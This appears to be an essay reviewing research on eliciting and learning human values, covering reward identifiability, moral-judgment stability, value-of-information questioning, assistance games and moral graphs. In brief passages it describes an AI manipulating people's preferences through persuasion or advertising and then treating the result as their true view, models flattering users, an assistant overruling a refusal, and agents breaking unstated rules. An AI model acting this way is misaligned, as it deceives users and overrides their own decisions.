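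Some ambiguity passes this test. For any function Φ that gives each state of the world a number, changing the reward for moving from state s to state s′ from R to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

doesn't change which behaviour is best. The system gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so over a whole sequence of actions everything cancels except the value of the starting state. No demonstration of optimal behaviour can reveal Φ, and an assistant doesn't need to know it.

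Comparisons can reveal a great deal if people make mistakes in the right way. Learning from comparisons usually relies on the noisy Bradley-Terry model, in which people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, a system can work out the total reward of every sequence of events, up to a constant, and so the best policy. If the nurse picks one option over another with probability P, then

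difference in reward = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

where β measures how consistent she is. A choice she makes 90% of the time therefore indicates twice the difference of a choice she makes 75% of the time. But if a quarter of her answers are wrong because the television is on, the formula will mistake distraction for weak preference. The result also requires that she can see everything relevant in the options she compares.

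Other theorems show how much depends on the assumed behaviour:

- *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows, for one class of problems, that watching two people with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can identify those rewards up to a constant. Both people must act optimally.
- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. Knowing that the person will eventually do well is not enough to recover all their preferences, because they may reveal little about the options they reject. The noisy model gives stronger guarantees, but it requires the person to estimate the value of every action perfectly.
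- *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns from several experts, some of whom may consistently give the reverse of the right answer. The data fit the true ranking and its opposite equally well. The system settles on the true one because it starts by trusting every expert equally and most of them are reliable.

Pooling answers from different people creates another ambiguity. Suppose half a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The population then splits evenly on every pair. It would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though everyone's second choice would be A rather than B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population, which requires rankings of at least three responses. In this example, a questioner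 could also tell the two populations apart by asking each person about all three pairs and keeping that person's answers together.

Forcing people to choose can hide indifference. A split of 60 to 40 could mean that everyone has a firm view, or that 20% prefer the first option and the other 80% don't care and choose at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far data from forced choices can separate these cases. Offering "no preference" as a third reply would help to tell them apart.

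Even if an AI system knew all of a person's choices, it would not know the scale of their preferences. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change what is best for them, so an assistant with one user doesn't need to know the scale. The scale matters when two users want the same thing. In an example from *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, Bob says the last cookie would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says it would give her 1, but neither knows how large the other's units are. They couldn't find out by asking more questions about cookies unless they assumed something about how the two scales compare.

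### When a bias looks like a different world

Watching someone may not even reveal that they have a bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time, but one diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. He will think the restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). If he misremembers meals at other restaurants in the same way, he will behave exactly like an unbiased diner in a town with better restaurants, provided the two start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only their choices can then tell the two diners apart better than guessing.

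An observer can reveal some biases by intervening. A person with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more confident they are. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad meals at a favourite restaurant, an unbiased diner will give up on it, but a sufficiently confident diner with this bias will keep going back. For any chosen error rate, the theorem gives a finite number of bad meals that is enough to tell the two diners apart. The same test fails for a diner who sometimes remembers good meals as bad but always recognises a bad one, because he reacts to the run of bad meals as an unbiased diner would.

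Biechy and colleagues tested their results with simulations and a small language model, not with people. An assistant would also need a very good reason to make its user's dinners worse. It could often do better by finding out how good the meals were, which the theorem assumes the observer cannot know.

### Values, judgement and expression

A person's answers also pass through a narrow channel. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback in two stages. Values U lead to a judgement H, and the person then expresses the judgement as an answer Y. The capacity of each stage is the most information it can carry in a given context, and the capacity of the whole channel is at most

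C = min(C_judgement, C_expression)

This follows from the data processing inequality. If the nurse's judgement contains only 2 bits of information about her values, an hour of fluent speech about that judgement cannot convey more than 2 bits about them.

Cao then derives a minimum error. Imagine M possible sets of values, all equally likely and different enough that acting on the wrong one is a clear mistake. If the right choice costs 0 and any wrong one costs 1, then with C in bits:

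average error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

If there are 64 possible answers to how many extra years of life would persuade the nurse to move, and C is 1 bit, the error is at least 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The formula has no term for dataset size, and Cao concludes that more feedback alone cannot reduce the error below this minimum.

That conclusion holds only when the system gets one answer about each newly drawn set of values. If a million strangers each answered one yes-or-no question, the system still wouldn't know any one stranger's figure. But the nurse can answer more than once, and another of Cao's results allows the total information to grow in proportion to the number of answers. After five different one-bit questions, the minimum error falls to zero, and a sixth reliable answer identifies her figure exactly.

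Asking more questions eventually stops helping if every answer depends on the same fixed judgement. A person's values (U) then affect her answers only through that judgement (H), so however many answers she gives, together they cannot contain more information about U than H does. Suppose she has never seen a good nursing home and pictures only the one where her mother died. Asking her ten times about nursing homes would show very accurately what she thinks of the one she pictures. Visiting a different home could reveal more about her values, because it would give her a new judgement to report.

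Cao's minimum also assumes that the context gives no information about which of the M sets of values is the true one, so a system that had already learned something about the nurse from text could need less than that minimum.

The inequalities are sound under these assumptions, but nobody has measured the capacities. Cao lists measuring them as future work. He also suggests that once a model has learned everything useful from feedback, further training fits it to quirks of the channel, which might explain why models flatter people. His suggestion is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

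### Answers that depend on the question

All of this assumes that U exists before anyone asks about it. Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to construct a preference only when asked. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Someone who already knew what the goods were worth to them would have had no reason to be swayed by the digits.

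Small changes in wording can have large effects on people's answers. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. The order of questions also matters. In a 1948 survey, just over a third of Americans would have let communist reporters work in the United States. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when the survey asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

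The two results suggest different remedies. When several wordings mean the same thing, a questioner can average the answers. But the question about American reporters reminded people of a principle of fairness that they apparently held, so their later, more considered answer may be a better guide to their values than an average of the later and earlier answers.

People are also unreliable at explaining their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. An assistant that asked for their reasons would have recorded a preference for a finer weave. This is a serious problem for elicitation, because questioners usually ask for reasons to predict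 choices in new situations.

### Asking again a week later

If people's values are definite and their answers reveal them, the answers should be much the same a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people in Britain and the United States whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered the same questions six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66.

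About half the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points, and 14% crossed the middle of the scale. Most people (54%) reversed their judgement on at least one dilemma. Dilemmas are meant to be hard, but questionnaires about general moral principles have produced similar correlations, mostly between 0.45 and 0.8.

A changed answer could be a sign of careful thought. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting the participants back for a third session, and analysed the ratings of 241 people after excluding 21 who failed an attention check. People whose ratings had changed once were more likely to change them again, which we wouldn't expect if a good reason had persuaded them. Only 16% said that they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Some of these people had not changed any rating, and the rest accounted for just a sixth of the changes.

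Asking again would help if each rating were a stable opinion plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.66 would then mean that 66% of the variation between people was stable. Assuming bell curves for both the opinions and the noise, one rating would convey about 0.8 bits about the stable part, and four ratings from different weeks would convey about 1.6. But if people make up a new opinion each time, the average describes how they tend to answer, which they may not endorse.

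Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions more often in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They described two patients at a time and asked people which one should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session.

People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any pair. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when, judging by their other choices, they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal.

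When almost everyone agrees on a question, each person's answer conveys less than 0.1 bits, because the system could have guessed it. Controversial questions are worth asking, but if everyone wavered at the average rate, each answer would convey only about 0.4 bits.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed on just 89%. Still, one session would be a poor basis for deciding who gets a kidney.

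### How much is there to report?

The same experiments also give some reason for hope, because people wavered mainly on close calls, where either choice was nearly as good by their own standards. A system that can tolerate small errors therefore loses little by guessing. Many judgements also hardly change. In the interview study described earlier, people who repeated a long set of survey questions after two weeks gave the same answer about 80% of the time.

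*value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that there is no single, unchanging set of human values to learn, because the right value to apply depends on small details of the situation. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but not your sister's bachelorette party. This example doesn't prove the point, because a person could have a longer fixed rule about parties that makes an exception for close family. The retest results are stronger evidence, because the answers changed even though the situation stayed the same.

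Better questions may also produce better reports. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a method that asks people which values apply in a situation and which of them are wiser. The answers form a "moral graph", in which a link records broad agreement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. The method treats changes in people's values as learning that a system should not cut off. The method is a sensible response to the survey about reporters, where a reminder of fairness changed many answers, but the talk gives no measurement of how much it improves people's reports.

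Reflection can also create the opinion it seems to uncover. In the study of the gambling puzzle, some people changed their minds about what was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI system could similarly show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that they really like the product. An assistant that spent an hour persuading the nurse to value company more than her house could record her new answer as her considered view, and she might give the same answer a week later.

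## What must people go on being asked?

Suppose an assistant has learned as much about the retired nurse's values as her answers so far can teach it. It would still have four reasons to go on asking her questions:

- Some facts about her are not in any text.
- Some situations are new, and nobody has judged them yet.
- Her values change.
- Some decisions are hers to make, even if the assistant could predict what she would decide.

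Missing facts, new situations and changing values all leave a system short of information, so a system that predicted people better could ask them less. But if people also need to be asked about some decisions because those decisions are theirs to make, better prediction would not remove that need.

### Facts, new situations and changing values

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant to book a flight to London without mentioning her budget, departure time or feelings about layovers. No model, however capable, can work these out from general knowledge. A model may guess some of them from past bookings, but those won't reflect recent changes. If the user hurt her knee this morning, her past bookings won't show that she now wants an aisle seat.

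*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* points out that AI systems also face situations no person has been in. One model can talk with hundreds of millions of people, and one recommendation system can determine what billions of people see. Someone who hints to a friend how to vote does little harm, but a model that gave the same hint to 100 million people could change the result of an election. Few people have considered what an adviser with that much reach should be allowed to say. If asked, they would have to form a new judgement, which a model might not be able to infer from their old ones.

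People's values also change, partly because of the technology they use. Shen and colleagues count among the main challenges for alignment that people's preferences may shift as AI becomes part of daily life. After a year of talking to an assistant every evening, the nurse might mind living alone much less, or much more. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems.

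Without such changes, a system might need to ask questions less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a system that can ask a mentor what to do. The goal is for the share of decisions it asks about to approach zero. For example, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of decisions, the system would ask about 1 in 100 of its first 10,000 decisions and 1 in 1,000 of its first million. But the paper assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy. If the mentor's views kept changing, a system that had almost stopped asking would fall behind them.

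### Decisions that belong to people

Some answers give someone a right or a duty that they did not have before, and predicting the answer does not do this. Everyone at a wedding knows what the couple will say, but the couple are not married until they say it. Similarly, even a perfect forecast of an election would not put anyone in office. If the nurse needs an operation, the surgeon must still get her permission, even if a perfect prediction shows that she would agree.

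*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* argues that the people who use AI systems should be able to endorse how developers arrived at the systems' values, even if those values are good. People who make a decision themselves can also change their minds until the last moment, and others can hold them responsible for it.

On the other hand, people delegate decisions all the time and rarely feel wronged. If a husband orders his wife's usual coffee and it's what she wanted, asking her would only have taken up her time. Asking can also do harm. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what they think she would want, because waiting for her answer could kill her. And people who face constant requests for permission learn to agree without reading them, as most of us do with the terms of a website.

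People also want to be asked partly because they suspect that others will guess wrong. Perfect prediction would remove that worry.

These objections hold for the coffee but not for the wedding or the operation, where a person's consent changes what others may do to her or require of her. Even then, she can often give permission in advance, and one standing instruction can cover many dinners as long as she can withdraw it. Respecting her right to decide might therefore take only a few questions a year, but she would still need to be asked some, however accurate prediction became.

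### Two hours a day at most

How much a person retains limits how much they could have to report. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a person retains about 42 million bits a year. Reporting all of them at the speed of speech, about 15 bits a second, would take just over two hours a day.

Far less should be enough. Most of what people remember from a day, such as the plot of a television series or the way to a new shop, has little to do with their values. An assistant can also learn much of the rest without asking, from a calendar or from what the person does. If we guess that 1% of the nurse's new memories concern her values, and the assistant has no other source for them, she would need 77 seconds a day to report them.

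Another estimate starts from how quickly values change. Suppose again that the nurse's values have 1,000 independent dimensions, and that the assistant's squared error on each is 1% of the variance between people. Suppose also that her position on each dimension has a correlation of 0.95 with her position a year later. If the assistant asks nothing for a year, its squared error grows to

0.95² × 1% + (1 − 0.95²) × 100% = 10.7% of the variance

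By the rate-distortion formula, bringing the error back down to 1% takes 1.7 bits per dimension (½ log₂ 10.7), or about 1,700 bits a year. That is fewer than five bits a day. If a quarter of her answers are wrong, she would have to give at least 25 answers a day. At five seconds each, that would take about two minutes. If her values changed faster, with a correlation of 0.8, she would need about three minutes a day.

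Nobody has measured the number of dimensions or how fast people's values change along them. But this estimate is probably too high for everyday use, because it assumes the assistant tracks every dimension, including ones that won't affect any upcoming decision.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is useful if the answer might lead the system to do something better. Dong and colleagues turn this into a rule, using a standard idea from decision theory:

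net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

The system asks the question with the highest net value, and acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose the assistant is thinking of inviting the nurse's sister to stay for a week. The visit is worth +10 to the nurse if she would welcome it and −20 if she would not, and not inviting her sister is worth 0. If the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she would welcome it, sending the invitation without asking is worth

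0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the AI system asks and gets a reliable answer, it will send the invitation only if the nurse wants the visit, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is 4 more than acting without asking, so the question is worth up to 4. If the probability that the nurse wants the visit is 95%, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and acting on an answer is worth 9.5, so the question is worth at most 1.

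| Probability that she would welcome it | Best value without asking | Value with a reliable answer | Most the question is worth | Information in the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The answer carries the most information when the probability is one half, but the question is worth the most at two-thirds, where inviting the sister and not inviting her are equally good bets. If both outcomes mattered 100 times as much, the question would be worth 100 times as much, although the answer would contain the same number of bits. This rule deals with the objection that bits do not measure importance, provided the system knows what is at stake.

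Mistaken answers make a question less valuable. If a quarter of the nurse's answers are wrong, asking her is worth only 1 when the assistant is 80% sure she wants the visit. At 95% it is worth nothing, because even after she said no, the assistant would still think she probably wanted the visit and would invite her sister. Few people would accept an assistant that overruled a plain refusal. The nurse's right to decide who stays in her house is a better guide here than the expected value.

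Acting first and letting the user correct any mistake can also be better than asking. If the nurse could call off the visit at a loss of 3, an unwelcome invitation would leave her 3 worse off instead of 20. With an 80% chance that the invitation is welcome, the question would then be worth at most 0.6.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a system that compares asking with acting. In one test, the system answered ambiguous questions for a simulated user, with and without letting the user correct wrong answers. Allowing corrections reduced the combined number of questions and corrections for only one of the methods compared, the researchers' own. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the researchers' method but asked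 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

In another test, the system had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. But language models played the users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, so we can learn little from them about how much real people would mind the questions.

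### Assistance games

The value of asking also underlies assistance games, a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a version in which both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. Both can therefore receive more reward if the person teaches the machine about θ, so the designer does not have to make asking or learning a separate goal.

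Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that ordinary training on human feedback discourages a model from asking a question before it answers, because the training rewards single responses that people rate highly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant had to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so identifying one would take about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely. The assistant could not ask questions, but it learned from what the person did. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the others at that height.

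In Minecraft, the assistant reduced the number of building actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. This suggests that a good assistant can save people many questions by watching them work. But learning from what people do is easier in Minecraft than in most of life, because every block is either right or wrong.

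Assistance games have two weaknesses as a model of value learning. The machine needs an accurate account of how people's actions depend on θ, which no amount of behaviour can establish without further assumptions. The 2016 definition also treats θ as fixed, so a machine that had learned it would have no reason to ask about it again. Finding the best pair of strategies is also computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes.

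### Does alignment require language?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that watching people will never be enough, and that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He compares an AI system to an agent, such as an employee or a lawyer, who acts on someone else's behalf. In a standard economic model, clients who know everything their agents know can write a contract that makes the agents act exactly as the clients would, even if the agents want something else.

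Conversely, two parties who want the same thing can fail for lack of information. In LaCroix's example, one player picks a number, and both win if the other guesses it. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of transferring information. Conveying complicated values requires a very flexible form of communication, and language is flexible enough because people can combine words to express any number of new meanings.

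He adds that behaviour is ambiguous, and that asking people what they prefer is faster than watching them. Speed matters most when the stakes are high and there isn't time to collect enough examples. Because values change, a system also can't rely on what it learned in training.

The argument from contracts is incomplete because a contract controls an employee through enforcement, and people might be unable to enforce one on a powerful AI system even if they knew everything it knew. Language is also not always the best way to convey what people want, such as how much salt they like in their soup. Neither objection undermines LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment. Without language, the nurse would have no practical way to tell an assistant what she would want in a situation that has not happened yet.

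LaCroix doubted that language models would help much, because he thought they had learned the form of language without its meaning. But he allowed that a purely functional understanding might be enough for some of these problems. Whether or not language models understand meaning, the two-hour AI interviews described earlier did transfer information about people.

### Do models ask when they should?

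Tests of whether models ask questions at the right time have found that they ask both too little and too much. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in six versions with something missing or ambiguous. It tested each model with four different programs for managing its tools, for 20,160 runs in all.

With complete instructions, the models succeeded 76.5% of the time. When the researchers left out the rules about what the models were allowed to do, they still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one missing rule every time, so their success rate was zero. The models could have asked whether there were any rules, but they did this so rarely that full answers to all their questions would have raised success to only about 3%. When the goal was missing instead, they asked more often, and answers would have raised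 success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

This pattern is worrying for value learning because unstated rules are often the ones people care about most. A model usually detects a missing goal because the work stops, but when a rule is missing, it may finish the job without any sign that something is wrong.

Other tests also find that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and asked fewer as the conversation went on. In the other, models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set it to reason for longer. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as it stood.

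A model can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of a task's instructions and supplied it at different points. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, models that never received the missing information succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying it 10% of the way through the task raised this to 78%, almost as high as supplying it at the start. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised it to only 50%, and supplying it more than 70% of the way through didn't help. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway through.

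In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late for a question about the goal. All three models are now about a year old.

The clearest evidence of asking too much comes from *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which let seven open models either answer a factual question or give up points to consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. With the largest deduction, consulting the expert took away at least 1.5 points, so even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5, which is worse than a wrong guess. The models still consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time.

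These questions were about facts, but the failure matters for questions about values too, because the models did not properly weigh the benefit of asking against the price. When given the expert's accuracy and the price, they picked the better option in only 58.5 to 69% of arithmetic problems. In a related test, a simple rule outside the model that compared the expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. Developers may therefore do better to calculate this separately than to leave it to the model.

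### Asking people who disagree

A system that serves millions of people also needs some rules that apply to all of them, and they will disagree about what those rules should be. A poll of 1,000 people can measure the disagreement cheaply, but deciding what to do about it is much harder.

People may also exaggerate. If a system adds up how much everyone says they would benefit, a person with a mild preference gains by claiming a strong one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a game where people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the system then acts for everyone. People who choose a worse option to mislead the system lose the benefit of the better one, which makes misleading it less attractive.

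*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes moral graph elicitation, a method that tries to identify the values underlying people's stated positions. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

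GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It summarised their answers on a card, which the participant could edit. Finally, each participant read three stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The median participant took 15 minutes, so the whole exercise took roughly 125 hours of people's time. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 links from one value to a wiser one.

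Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The method also gave weight to relevant experience. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the ranking that followed chains of links but fell slightly in the one that only counted votes.

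The researchers compared their method with Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. They repeated that process with similar samples, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question. They also argue that voting favours vague statements. For example, one principle from the Anthropic project tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI revised some of the passages where they did not.

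Some of the evidence for the moral graph is weak. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. They were also about as likely to pick values that came from a different question (38.3%) as from their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to reflect the difference between a question about abortion and one about homework. Nobody had trained a model on the graph at the time of the study, so participants were judging the process without seeing how a model would behave.

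The graph also leaves some disagreements unresolved. The researchers omitted about 4% of conflicts because they could find no value that both sides thought wiser. They expect some questions are really struggles over power, in which one side must lose. For those, they suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.
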